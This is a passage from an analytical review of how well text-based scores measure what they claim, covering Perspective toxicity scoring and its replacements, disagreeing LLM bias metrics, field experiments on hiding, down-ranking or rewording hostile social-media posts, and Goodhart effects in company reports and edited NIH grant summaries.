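These experiments used small models that are now obsolete, and developers today rely far more on training with human or AI preferences than on deleting web pages. Methods of measuring toxicity have changed less. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) make small random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, see which changes lower the reply's toxicity score, and move the prompt in that direction. They stop as soon as the score falls below 0.5. They scored the results with Perspective and, because it changes over time, also rescored the rival methods, including one from 2025.

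Saglam and Kalogerias justify the threshold by citing a finding that it agreed with human raters 88% of the time. That number means little without the share of toxic texts in the sample. If raters judged nine in ten texts harmless, a program that called everything harmless would agree with them 90% of the time. The 88% figure also describes ordinary text, whereas this method searches for replies with low scores, some of which will be low because the classifier made a mistake.

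Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, return to word lists for part of their method. A language model generates text freely, flags its own offensive expressions and lists the most frequent ones. Whenever it later produces a listed word, it checks the meaning of the whole sentence and rewrites it if necessary. Checking the whole sentence is a sensible way to account for context. The researchers then train the model to prefer the rewritten sentences. For one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the share of toxic replies fell from 39.5% to 20.0%, with "toxic" again defined as a Perspective score above 50%.

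The test prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities that mostly avoid slurs. Perspective is weakest on this kind of text. In a preliminary test, the same Llama model sorted ToxiGen's sentences into toxic and harmless with almost no errors, so it may have been able to classify its own replies more accurately than Perspective, which scored them.

The same difficulty affects *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), which replicates an older method called DExperts. The method steers GPT-2 with two helper models, one trained on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments, both from a Jigsaw dataset. Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, rated 100% of the replies to ordinary prompts as safe, and 98.5% of the replies to ToxiGen prompts. Surana and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that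 the method works less well on implicit hate. But a classifier that misses implicit hate could rate 98.5% of replies as safe even if many of them contained it. Since the helper models were trained on Jigsaw's data, the result is mainly evidence that the method is consistent with Jigsaw's classifier.

### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Researchers still relied on Perspective in its final year. For example, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to score posts from the 2024 American election. After December nobody will be able to check or repeat such scores. Hartmann and colleagues have saved 5.9 million Perspective scores, from 77 datasets, as a fixed record for later comparison.

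None of the replacements avoids all the old problems. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained an open detector that beats Perspective, but their comparison used Civil Comments, another Jigsaw dataset. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name, which would repeat the problem Pozzobon and colleagues found.

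Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models whose weights anyone can download, take a written policy along with the text. A football forum and a school could therefore use different definitions and keep the version of the model they had tested. This is an improvement, but it also makes the score depend on the policy's wording, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers seldom track versions of their prompts. They conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures and where that measurement stops applying.

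### Two measures of one bias

One way to check a score is to measure the same quality another way and see whether the results agree. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) did this for language models' bias against LGBTQ people. Both measures used the same stereotypes, taken from a survey of LGBTQ people, so any disagreement had to come from the method of measurement.

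The usual method compares the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, one applying the stereotype to a minority and the other to the majority. The alternative tests inference, for example whether the model more readily infers that James is a danger to children from the statement that James is queer than from the statement that James is heterosexual. Each method gives the percentage of cases in which the model favours the stereotype, and 50 counts as unbiased.

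The researchers tried eight formulas for the inference score and compared each with the usual score across 18 versions of six models. The highest $R^2$ was 0.328, so one score accounted for at most a third of the variation in the other. The eight formulas were also weakly correlated with each other. Only five of the 28 pairs had an $R^2$ above 0.5, and the highest was for two nearly identical formulas.

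The disagreement could reverse a conclusion. When the researchers gave one version of BERT, a model from 2018, further training on news about LGBTQ people, its bias fell from 71 to 59 on the usual measure but rose from 63 to 80 on the simplest inference measure, so a developer could truthfully report either result. This may be partly because the simplest formula depends only on which of two probabilities is larger, so a difference between 0.001 and 0.002 counts as much as one between 0.1 and 0.9. All the models were small and old, and larger ones tended to show smaller gaps between the two methods. Still, two scores with "bias" in their names do not necessarily measure the same thing.

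### The case for an imperfect score

Large sites receive more comments than any staff could read, and reading abuse all day can cause moderators lasting psychological harm. Perspective typically returned a score in a tenth of a second, free of charge. It also gave the same text the same score every time, until Jigsaw changed the model. Human raters are less consistent. In the DeepMind experiment, their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so some of the gap between the score and human judgement comes from disagreement among humans.

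Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which Perspective detected real-world hate speech very poorly but still did better than the models that academic researchers had built. They also concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

The validity a score needs depends on its use. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation, and the New York Times used the scores to group comments for human moderators. If a harmless comment is grouped wrongly, a moderator can correct the mistake. Averages over many texts are also more reliable than single scores, as the human ratings of the DeepMind models showed.

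But averaging only helps if the errors are similar on both sides of a comparison. Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether toxic posts reflect how partisans talk among themselves or how they attack the other side. A swear word may be friendly among allies and hostile towards an opponent, and a score that doesn't account for the addressee could rate both uses alike. Averaging over millions of posts would not remove that error. The defence is therefore good for sorting a moderator's queue but much weaker for comparing groups or training a model, where nobody reviews each decision.

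### Evidence that would establish validity

Nobody can test a toxicity score until its makers say which harm it measures and for whom. It is possible to measure how likely an American crowd worker is to call a text rude, and Perspective may have done so well, but this is different from the silencing that first motivated the project.

A score for offence should match the judgements of people who have read the whole conversation, including members of the groups it concerns. The score's makers should report how closely it matches them separately for each dialect and language. They should also test the same sentence in different settings, once as an attack and once quoted by someone objecting to it. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give both the same score, so this test would show how much the missing context reduces its accuracy. Raters should also read plenty of low-scoring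 texts, because a study that samples only high-scoring ones can find false alarms but not missed abuse.

If a developer has used a toxicity score to train or filter a model, human raters need to judge the new model's output, and they should not be the people whose labels trained the classifier. Even if the score matches raters' judgements on ordinary comments, it may not match them on the new model's output, because optimisation changes which texts get low scores. The developer should also check what the model can no longer write or understand.

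Testing whether a toxicity score measures silencing requires evidence about behaviour. A forum could record whether people stop posting after they receive a high-scoring reply, and compare them with similar users who received a low-scoring one. But heated topics might cause both nasty replies and early departures, so a better test would withhold a random half of the high-scoring replies and compare how many people in each group were still posting a month later. If those who received the replies left at the same rate as those who didn't, the score would not be measuring the harm that Jigsaw set out to reduce, however well it agreed with the raters.

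## Does gentler wording change how people behave?

Several experiments have kept hostile posts away from people at random, softened them, or asked their authors to think again. A toxicity score treats all three alike. Suppose that nine replies in a thread score 0.05 and one, which wraps an argument in an insult, scores 0.85. The average is 0.13, and a site can bring it down to 0.05 in three ways:

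| What the site does | What readers receive | What the author experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the reply | Neither the argument nor the insult | Usually nothing |
| Offers a politer version, which the author accepts | The argument without the insult | An interruption and a suggested text |
| Asks the author to reconsider, and the author deletes it | Neither the argument nor the insult | An interruption and a hint of disapproval |

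If behaviour then improves, the gentler wording may be the reason, but so may the missing argument or the author's moment of reflection.

### Hiding hostile posts

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension. It recorded their activity for two weeks. For 391 of them, chosen at random, it then spent six weeks hiding posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 for toxicity, mainly on Detoxify. This removed 6.6% of the content the platforms sent them. Other posts usually moved up to fill the gap, so users had little reason to notice.

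| Outcome | Change | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day | −9% |
| Time on YouTube | −0.6 minutes a day | −7% |
| Time on Twitter | −0.4 minutes a day (not significant) | −1% |
| Posts and comments loaded on Facebook, including hidden ones | −16 a day | −23% |
| Time on 38 other social sites | +1.8 minutes a day | +22% |
| Toxicity of users' own Facebook posts | −0.011 | −30% |
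| Toxicity of users' own tweets | −0.019 | −25% |

Facebook users also saw 27% fewer adverts, which gives the company a reason to leave toxic posts up. The evidence is weaker for the three platforms together than for Facebook alone. After the usual adjustment for similarity between the same person's days, the fall in the overall engagement index was significant only at the 10% level.

Hartmann and colleagues cite this experiment against Jigsaw's assumption that toxic comments drive people away. But someone who leaves a discussion because of abuse may stay on Facebook, and even spend longer there looking for another. Engagement also fell more among people who had seen more toxic content than average before the experiment, and they may mind it least.

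Users' own posts may have become less toxic because hostility spreads by imitation, or because people who see no insults have none to answer. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on an Indian platform that separates two similar causes. Users there shared fewer toxic posts, more because they viewed fewer posts altogether than because they became less likely to share a toxic one.

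Much larger trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, found no change in behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials with 100,000 users each. In 2022 Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after a member had reported them, by which time many people had read them, so views fell by just 12%. From November 2023 it scored everything with Perspective as soon as it appeared and hid whatever reached 0.70, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. But people visited, read and wrote as much as before, and wrote as many offensive posts. The trials were big enough to detect effects as small as about 0.02 standard deviations.

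The two sets of results may be compatible. Nextdoor's threshold was much higher, and its members use their real names and see little abuse. In the 2022 trial, about two of every 330 comments they viewed had been reported as offensive, so a filter had far less to remove than the 6.6% that the browser extension hid.

Grüning and Katsaros also describe a study of Facebook. When Facebook removed a comment and told the person who wrote it, that person became less likely to post similar ones, but hiding a comment without telling the person did not change their behaviour. Both actions would lower a thread's average toxicity score, so the change in behaviour probably came from the notice rather than the lower score.

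### Less time online is not the same as harm

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that users who spend less time on Facebook do not necessarily like it less. Someone may hate coming across a vicious post but be unable to resist reading the comments underneath. In that case, more such posts would keep that person more engaged but make them feel worse.

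In a survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. The researchers then asked people how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts again. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, though the evidence was weak. They wanted no more for a post that merely contained swearing than for a milder version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. Hateful posts and posts with swearing both tend to get high toxicity scores, so a filter based on those scores removes some posts that people may want to avoid and others that they enjoy.

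Lower engagement does not show that users are better off either. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a similar extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that scored above 0.33 on Perspective. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than in the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms was about 12 percentage points higher.

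Some people in the control group had an extension that hid a similar amount of content at random, and their symptoms did not change. The harm therefore came from losing toxic posts rather than from gaps in the feed. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. Angry posts are unpleasant, but readers can learn from them what people they know care about.

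This result is surprising and needs to be replicated. The main analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout rates were similar in both groups. If the explanation is right, a gentler version of the cousin's post might spare the reader the insult without making them lonely. The trial cannot show this, because hiding a post removes both its tone and its content.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

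Re-ranking is a milder form of hiding, since users can still find the post if they scroll far enough. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested re-ranking on X in the summer before the 2024 American election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party and support for partisan violence. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

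In one experiment, a browser extension moved hostile posts down people's X feeds for a week, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Participants then felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment that added hostile posts, they felt 2.5 degrees colder. Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger while scrolling, on a 100-point scale. The difference in anger had disappeared by the final survey. Time on X and the rate of likes and reposts did not change significantly.

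The opposite effects of adding and removing posts are good evidence that the posts matter. But the model selected posts for the attitudes they expressed, not for rude words. It could select a calmly worded post in favour of partisan violence but not a post full of swearing about a referee, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of tone.

A longer trial used Perspective itself. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative moved up posts that scored well on Perspective's newer measures of compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did this and moved down posts that scored highly for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities.

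Only the version that also demoted hostile posts significantly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.042 standard deviations. But the two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the extra step may have added nothing. A third alternative, which added news from reliable sources and left hostile posts where they were, reduced hostility by about the same amount (0.044). Across all five alternatives, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and their well-being did not change. Cleaner feeds therefore do not always reduce the time people spend on a platform, and this trial does not support the finding that they make people anxious.

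### Offering a politer version

In the most direct test of gentler wording, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and asked them to discuss the subject privately online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. At every other turn, it intercepted that person's message and offered three alternatives, which the writer could send, edit or ignore. Writers accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

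The alternatives used different techniques. Take an invented message, "You people never think. Background checks don't stop criminals":

| Technique | Possible rewording |
|---|---|
| Politeness | "I'm not convinced that background checks stop criminals." |
| Restatement | "You want checks to keep guns away from criminals. I don't think they do." |
| Validation | "I can see you care a lot about safety. I don't think checks stop criminals." |

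All three would probably get a low toxicity score, but only the last two show that the writer has taken in what the other person said.

People whose partners received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. They also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents in general, and about 6 points among those whose partners received all four planned suggestions. Only 44% of participants had conversations long enough for all four, though Argyle and colleagues compared them with control conversations of the same length. Participants' views on gun laws changed no more than in the control group, as the researchers had intended. Almost three months later, they no longer detected the other effects.

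This is good evidence that rewording can change how a person feels about a conversation, at least for a short time. It is weaker evidence that politeness has this effect, because plain politeness made up 40% of the accepted suggestions and the rest were restatement or validation. Writers chose among the three themselves, so differences in the results could partly reflect differences between the writers. The design aimed to make the partner feel understood, which is a likelier cause of the effect than the absence of rude words.

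The writers did not rate the conversation as better, but their respect for opponents rose about as much as their partners' did. Nobody had softened the messages the writers received, although their partners may have answered more kindly. The writers had also stopped every other turn to read courteous versions of their own opinions, which the control group did not do, and reflecting during those pauses could explain some of the change.

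Software can improve the text across a site without doing much for its users. Change.org added an AI tool for writing petitions in 2023, and, as the title of *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) indicates, this changed the petitions but not their results. On Reddit, political comments scored as less hostile and less toxic after the release of ChatGPT, but *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) cautions against concluding that the users had become more civil. Earnest partisans may have started posting more with ChatGPT's help while abusive users carried on as before, which alone would lower the average hostility and toxicity scores.

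### Asking authors to think again

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that left any rewording to the author. When users pressed "Reply" on a message that Twitter's classifier judged offensive, a box showed the text and let them send, edit or delete it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, compared 109,501 users who could see the box with 109,551 who could not. Over six weeks, the first group sent 5.80 offensive replies per user, 6.4% fewer than the second group's 6.20. The total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt did not seem to discourage people from talking.

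Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers examined 100 of the revisions. Of these, 37 were less offensive than the original and three were more offensive. In 23 the user had changed nothing of substance, and in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

A rough calculation from the published figures shows how much of the fall came from gentler wording:

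| Source of the fall | Offensive replies avoided per user |
|---|---|
| Users wrote fewer offensive drafts | 0.12 |
| Users cancelled a draft | 0.17 |
| Users revised a draft until raters no longer found it offensive | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.44 |

The total is close to the 0.40 that Katsaros and colleagues measured, so the breakdown is probably about right. The breakdown assumes that cancelled replies stayed cancelled. On these numbers, rewording accounts for about a third of the fall, and the rest came from things people decided not to say.

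The first row is the best evidence that the prompt affected more than the message on the screen. Users who had seen the prompt were 4.3% less likely to write a second offensive draft during the trial and 12.9% less likely to write a fifth. They may have become more thoughtful, wanted to avoid another interruption, or suspected that Twitter was watching. The trial used only one version of the prompt, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The effect also weakened with repetition, as people cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at later ones.

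Prompted tweets also drew a slightly smaller share of offensive replies from people outside the experiment, 2.9% compared with 3.1% for equivalent tweets in the control group (p = 0.02). That is one fewer offensive reply in 500. Katsaros and colleagues take this as a sign that milder tweets lead to milder conversations. But the prompted group's tweets exclude those that people cancelled. If people tended to cancel their most provocative replies, the remaining tweets would attract less abuse even if nobody had softened their wording.

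Other attempts to influence what people post have had mixed results. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. The behaviour of the 893 participants over the next month did not differ significantly from that of a control group. A conversation gives people far more opportunity to reflect than a pop-up box does, but it comes after they have posted, when they may no longer care about the comment. By contrast, *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) found that priming users of an experimental platform with norms such as curiosity slightly lowered the toxicity scores of their posts, without requiring anyone to reconsider or reword a particular message. The scores were already low, so the change may have made little difference to readers.

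### An experiment that would separate the causes

Some researchers have compared parts of these interventions. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) describes an experiment with separate groups for moving posts down, putting a warning on them and removing them. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), some of the 103 participants received an emotional analysis of their own comment and others received an analysis of somebody else's. An experiment to test whether wording itself matters would also have to separate what the author goes through from what the reader receives.

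An experiment could recruit adults for online discussions who agree in advance that software may alter or withhold messages. Whenever someone drafts a reply with a toxicity score above a threshold, the software would save the draft and randomly send it at once, impose a ten-second wait without explanation, or ask the author to reconsider. Whatever the author did next, a separate random draw would decide whether the reader gets the saved draft, nothing, a polite version of the draft, or a polite version that also acknowledges the reader's view. Human raters would check that both polite versions kept the author's argument, and the researchers would use only pairs with nearly equal toxicity scores.

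| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Original and polite version | Removing the insult affects the reader |
| Polite version and nothing | The argument matters to the reader even without the insult |
| Polite versions with and without acknowledgement | Feeling heard matters when the score stays the same |
| Sending at once and waiting | A pause alone affects the author |
| Waiting and a request to reconsider | The request adds something to the pause |

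For readers, the outcomes would be how well understood they felt, how human raters judged their answers, and whether they were still taking part a month later. For authors, the outcome would be the tone of the drafts they wrote after the prompts had stopped. The toxicity score would be used to select the messages but not to judge the results.

A few thousand people might be enough to measure whether readers feel understood, since the gun-law experiment did so with 1,574. Effects on other people's replies would be much harder to detect. Even the conventional 80% chance of detecting a drop from 3.1% to 2.9% would require roughly 116,000 replies for each version of the message, so a large platform would have to run that part of the test.

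## Does a word measure stay accurate once people write with it in mind?

In the experiments on comments, software intervened after someone had drafted a message. Many writers need no such intervention because they already know a program will score their text. Public companies know that investors' software counts the negative words in their reports, and since 2025 American scientists have known that officials look for certain words in grant summaries. Goodhart's law predicts that counts of these words will become less informative, just as gender-fair job titles may become less informative if every employer uses them.

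A count can fall because writers have changed what they do, or because they now describe the same thing in other words. The lower count is correct in the first case, but in the second the count has become less accurate. Most of the difficulty in this research is in telling the two apart.

### Negative words in company reports

The finance dictionary that Tim Loughran helped to build gave companies a published list of words to avoid. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether American companies avoided those words in 359,819 annual and quarterly reports filed between 2003 and 2016.

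They could not see who read each report, so they used the download records of the regulator's website. If one internet address fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in a day, they counted it as a machine. Machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016, and the heaviest users included hedge funds such as Renaissance and Two Sigma. They measured a company's expected machine readership as the average number of machine downloads of its reports over roughly the previous year.

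Cao and colleagues then used a difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed. These invented figures show the method, in negative words per 1,000:

| Word list and type of company | Before 2011 | After 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance list, many machine readers | 17 | 14 | −3 |
| Finance list, few machine readers | 16 | 14 | −2 |
| Older general list, many machine readers | 40 | 39 | −1 |
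| Older general list, few machine readers | 41 | 40 | −1 |

Companies with many machine readers and companies with few both use fewer finance-list words after 2011, perhaps because the economy has improved. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affected all companies equally, and leaves a fall of one word per 1,000 among those with many machine readers. The same subtraction for the older list, the Harvard General Inquirer, gives zero. The method assumes that the two groups' word use would have changed in parallel if nobody had published the finance list, which is reasonable because it had done so up to 2010.

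After 2011, a rise of one standard deviation in machine readership, or roughly six times as many downloads, was associated with about one fewer negative word from the finance list per 1,000 words, against an average of 16. Use of words on the older list did not fall. Litigious and uncertain words, counted using lists that accompanied the negative one, also declined more at companies with many machine readers.

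The older list is a weaker control than it looks because almost three-quarters of its negative words are not usually negative in finance, and companies use them however well they are doing. If the companies that machines read most also recovered best from the 2008 crisis, they would use fewer negative words from the finance list, but their use of those on the older list would hardly change. Cao and colleagues controlled for profits, growth and share returns, which should remove much of this effect.

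The June 2022 draft of *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* offers a better argument that companies edited deliberately. In one version of the analysis, companies with many machine readers used significantly more words from the older list after 2011. Replacing finance-list words with synonyms found only on the older list would produce this increase, whereas better business results would not.

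Even for the words that declined most, it is unclear whether companies were avoiding them. Cao and colleagues compared the use of words that appear on the finance list but not the older one in 2004–2010 and 2012–2016. "Restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "closure" were among those with the largest percentage falls, of between 10% and 35%. But the earlier period includes the financial crisis, when more companies had closures to report. Similarly, a company that stopped writing "restatement" may have switched to another term, or may have had no corrections to make to its accounts.

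### When editing makes a ranking worse

Negative-word counts could still help investors compare companies after a good deal of editing. If every company cut the same number of negative words per 1,000, their ranking would stay the same. The ranking becomes less reliable when some companies edit more than others. Suppose a struggling company would naturally use 20 negative words per 1,000 and a sound one 17. If only the struggling company edits its report, and cuts four of those words per 1,000, it will look like the healthier of the two.

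Companies edited by different amounts. The published version of the study, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), reports a stronger effect among companies that needed outside finance and among those with a lower risk of lawsuits. The first result is bad for investors, who most need to judge the companies seeking their money. The second suggests that legal risk partly deters companies from distorting the word count. Cao and colleagues point out that investors would soon learn nothing from the words if companies could make their language more positive without consequences.

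The average effect was modest. The middle half of reports had between 12 and 20 finance-list words per 1,000, so one fewer per 1,000 moves a report about an eighth of the way across that range. This would change the ranking of companies with similar counts but would seldom make a disastrous year look like a good one.

Companies still have an incentive to edit their text when the software reading it takes account of context. In the 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues repeat the test with the language model BERT, which judges words by the text around them. After BERT's release in 2018, negative sentiment as measured by BERT fell more at companies whose investors had more expertise in AI. The regulator's download records ended in 2017, so they had to estimate machine readership from who owned the shares. A company cannot look up which words BERT scores as negative, but it can run a draft through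 similar software and revise it. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that investor-relations departments do this, and mention that the chief executive of Man Group, an investment firm, took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might detect.

The BERT result is harder to interpret than the one from 2011. A count of negative words falls when a writer swaps a listed word for an unlisted synonym, but BERT's score should fall much less unless the passage itself becomes more positive. Companies may therefore have changed what they reported as well as how they phrased it. BERT is also small by current standards, so the result doesn't show how easily companies could influence the models that investors use today.

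### Talking about diversity and employing diverse staff

Company reports also affect scores for social values. Refinitiv and Sustainalytics, for example, rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters and rely heavily on what those companies choose to disclose. In principle, a company can improve its rating by writing more about its good intentions.

In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) compared how much companies wrote about diversity with how diverse their workforces were. They counted terms such as "diversity and inclusion" and "pay equity" in the regulatory filings of nearly all American public companies from 2008 to 2021. They measured workforce diversity as the share of American employees who were women or non-white, which the data company Revelio Labs estimates from online profiles and employees' names.

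Companies with more diverse staff used diversity terms more often, but staff diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in use. Over the period, use of the terms increased fivefold, while staff diversity changed only modestly.

Baker and colleagues then ranked companies each year on both measures and subtracted the staffing percentile from the talk percentile. A company in the 80th percentile for talk and the 30th for staffing gets +50. They call any company with a positive result a "diversity washer", which is harsh for one in the 51st percentile for talk and the 50th for staffing. The definition also inevitably covers about half of all companies.

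These companies had overall ESG ratings about 12% higher than the others at Refinitiv and 1.5% higher at Sustainalytics, after adjustment for size, profitability, industry and other differences. In the researchers' plots of the ratings against both measures, ratings rose with talk but had no visible relation to staffing. A rating system that rewards disclosure and cannot check staffing would produce this result even if no company meant to mislead.

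Other records support the accusation more strongly. Companies that talked about diversity more than their staffing warranted had about 38% higher odds of a penalty for discrimination, though such penalties were rare. In the following years, their staff also became slightly less diverse relative to other companies' staff, which counts against the kinder interpretation that they were describing plans they had not yet carried out. The decline was clearest when senior and junior employees were considered separately.

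The study is good evidence that companies' talk about diversity is a poor guide to which of them employ diverse staff. It is much weaker evidence that a given company could raise its rating by adding diversity-related words, because many of the results lose statistical significance when the analysis compares each company with itself over time.

Nathan Goldman and Yuan Zhang reached a more favourable conclusion, summarised in *Social Washing or Credible Communication?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In 2020 the American securities regulator began requiring companies to describe their workforce in annual reports. Goldman and Zhang studied 2,221 of the resulting filings, over 80% of which expressed a commitment to diversity. Companies that disclosed more had better diversity ratings from employees on Glassdoor, higher overall satisfaction and higher productivity, so Goldman and Zhang consider the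 disclosures credible.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that talk goes with something good on average, but a relationship that holds on average can be almost useless for judging one company. If the correlation between talk and staff diversity were 0.1, talk would account for 1% of the variation in staff diversity. Someone who picked whichever of two companies talked more would find the one with more diverse staff about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

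The studies also used different records. Employees can tell whether a workplace treats them well, which a headcount cannot show, but the same publicity that goes into the annual report may influence their opinions. Productivity is an even less direct measure, since a well-run company might have both productive staff and a careful communications department. Baker and colleagues have the more relevant evidence on the narrow question of whom a company employs.

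### Grant summaries that lost flagged words

Companies choose their own words, even if they write with a reader in mind. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, the organisation that counted the words also asked for some of them to be removed.

According to BMJ Group, researchers writing in *The BMJ* counted words related to diversity and other politically sensitive subjects in the abstracts of 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants. They used lists that the *New York Times* and the writers' organisation PEN America compiled. The rate fell 51%, from 11.11 per 1,000 words in October 2024 to 5.42 in November. It fell only 25% between January 2024 and June 2025, so October may have been an unusually high month.

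NIH funds different projects each month, so a change in the mix could explain some of the fall. The researchers therefore also compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants. In these pairs, the listed words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. This is strong evidence that people edited the abstracts, though it does not show who did so or whether the research changed.

Oddly, the sharp drop came before the new administration took office in January 2025. This may be because an award's date does not show when somebody last edited its abstract. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, looked at continuing awards that had contained flagged words and that NIH had renewed before 20 January 2025. The summaries of 23% of these awards had changed, evidently after the renewal, compared with fewer than 1% of similar awards without flagged words.

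Under NIH guidance from March 2025, which Xie and colleagues quote from a lawsuit, officials were to review awards for content on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) before releasing money. If an award used DEI language but did not support DEI activities, they were to request a new version with "the DEI language removed". A federal court overturned the directives in June 2025.

The edits were more sensitive to meaning than a word count would have been. They removed the flagged words from 2.4% of summaries that used them only incidentally, as in "a minority of cells", but removed every word used in the flagged sense from 40.6% of summaries that had one. The edits also removed nearby words. When every mention of Hispanic people shared a sentence with a listed term, 23% of revised summaries still named them, compared with 44% when at least one mention was in a sentence without a listed term.

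### A spending category based on the same text

NIH also uses grant text to report its spending to Congress. Software sorts awards into more than 300 categories using their titles, abstracts, statements of public health relevance and specific aims. One category covers research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Removing a population's name from a summary could therefore remove the project from that category's official total.

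Xie and colleagues followed projects in this category that NIH kept funding in the 2025 financial year. Of the 778 projects whose summaries had not changed, 773 kept the category (99.4%), compared with 44 of the 281 whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population (15.7%). Revision alone does not explain the difference. In a smaller group of projects with strong earlier evidence of work on such populations, 35 of the 38 whose revised summaries still named one kept the category.

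The comparison is limited because officials may have reviewed the unchanged projects less closely, and they may have altered the specific aims, which are not public. The figures also leave out projects that NIH stopped funding. For example, 47% of awards that named sexual and gender minorities appeared as terminated at some point, compared with 5% of all awards, although most of those 47% later appeared as possibly reinstated.

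Xie and colleagues tested whether the groups named in grant summaries matched the people studied by checking the names against records independent of the summaries, including the number of people from each group enrolled in clinical trials. When a grant's title named Black populations, the share of Black participants in its trials was 60 percentage points higher than in trials from grants that did not name them. When the name appeared only elsewhere in the summary, the difference was 30 points. For Hispanic participants, the differences were 75 and 23 points.

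Only 2% of new awards had suitable trial data, so these figures describe clinical trials better than laboratory work. Within that group, the names had been a good guide to whom the research involved, and librarians' subject labels on published articles showed the same pattern. The edits removed useful information that the category had relied on.

### What the reviewers found

Three reviewers, two of them from the study's own team, compared the documents without seeing which projects had lost the category. Their findings do not fully support the conclusion that the research stayed the same and only its label changed.

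| Question | Projects reviewed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the project fit the category in 2024? | 50 chosen at random from those that lost the name and the category | 42 did, and 8 only involved the population |
| Did the edit change the stated aims? | 70 that lost the name | 49 had aims recast, 20 had only the wording changed, and 1 had a complete rewrite |
| Did the 2025 summary fit the category if read alone? | The same 70 | 63 did not |
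| Do records from 2025–2026 show research that fits the category? | The same 50 as in the first row | 9 do, 14 show only involvement, and 27 have no usable records |

The third row means that the software classified the new summaries correctly, so checking a category against the text would have revealed no error. In most cases the edits also changed the project's stated aims, which goes well beyond deleting a name. The reviewers often disagreed at first about how the aims had changed (their agreement was 0.47, close to that of the raters in the DeepMind toxicity experiment), so the figure of 49 is less certain than the others.

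A rewritten aim may describe new research or just redescribe the old research. The last row cannot show which, because eight of the nine projects with suitable recent records were reporting work done before 2025, and the ninth gave no dates. Few projects leave such records in any year. Among ten comparison projects that had kept the category, only three had recent records of research that fitted it.

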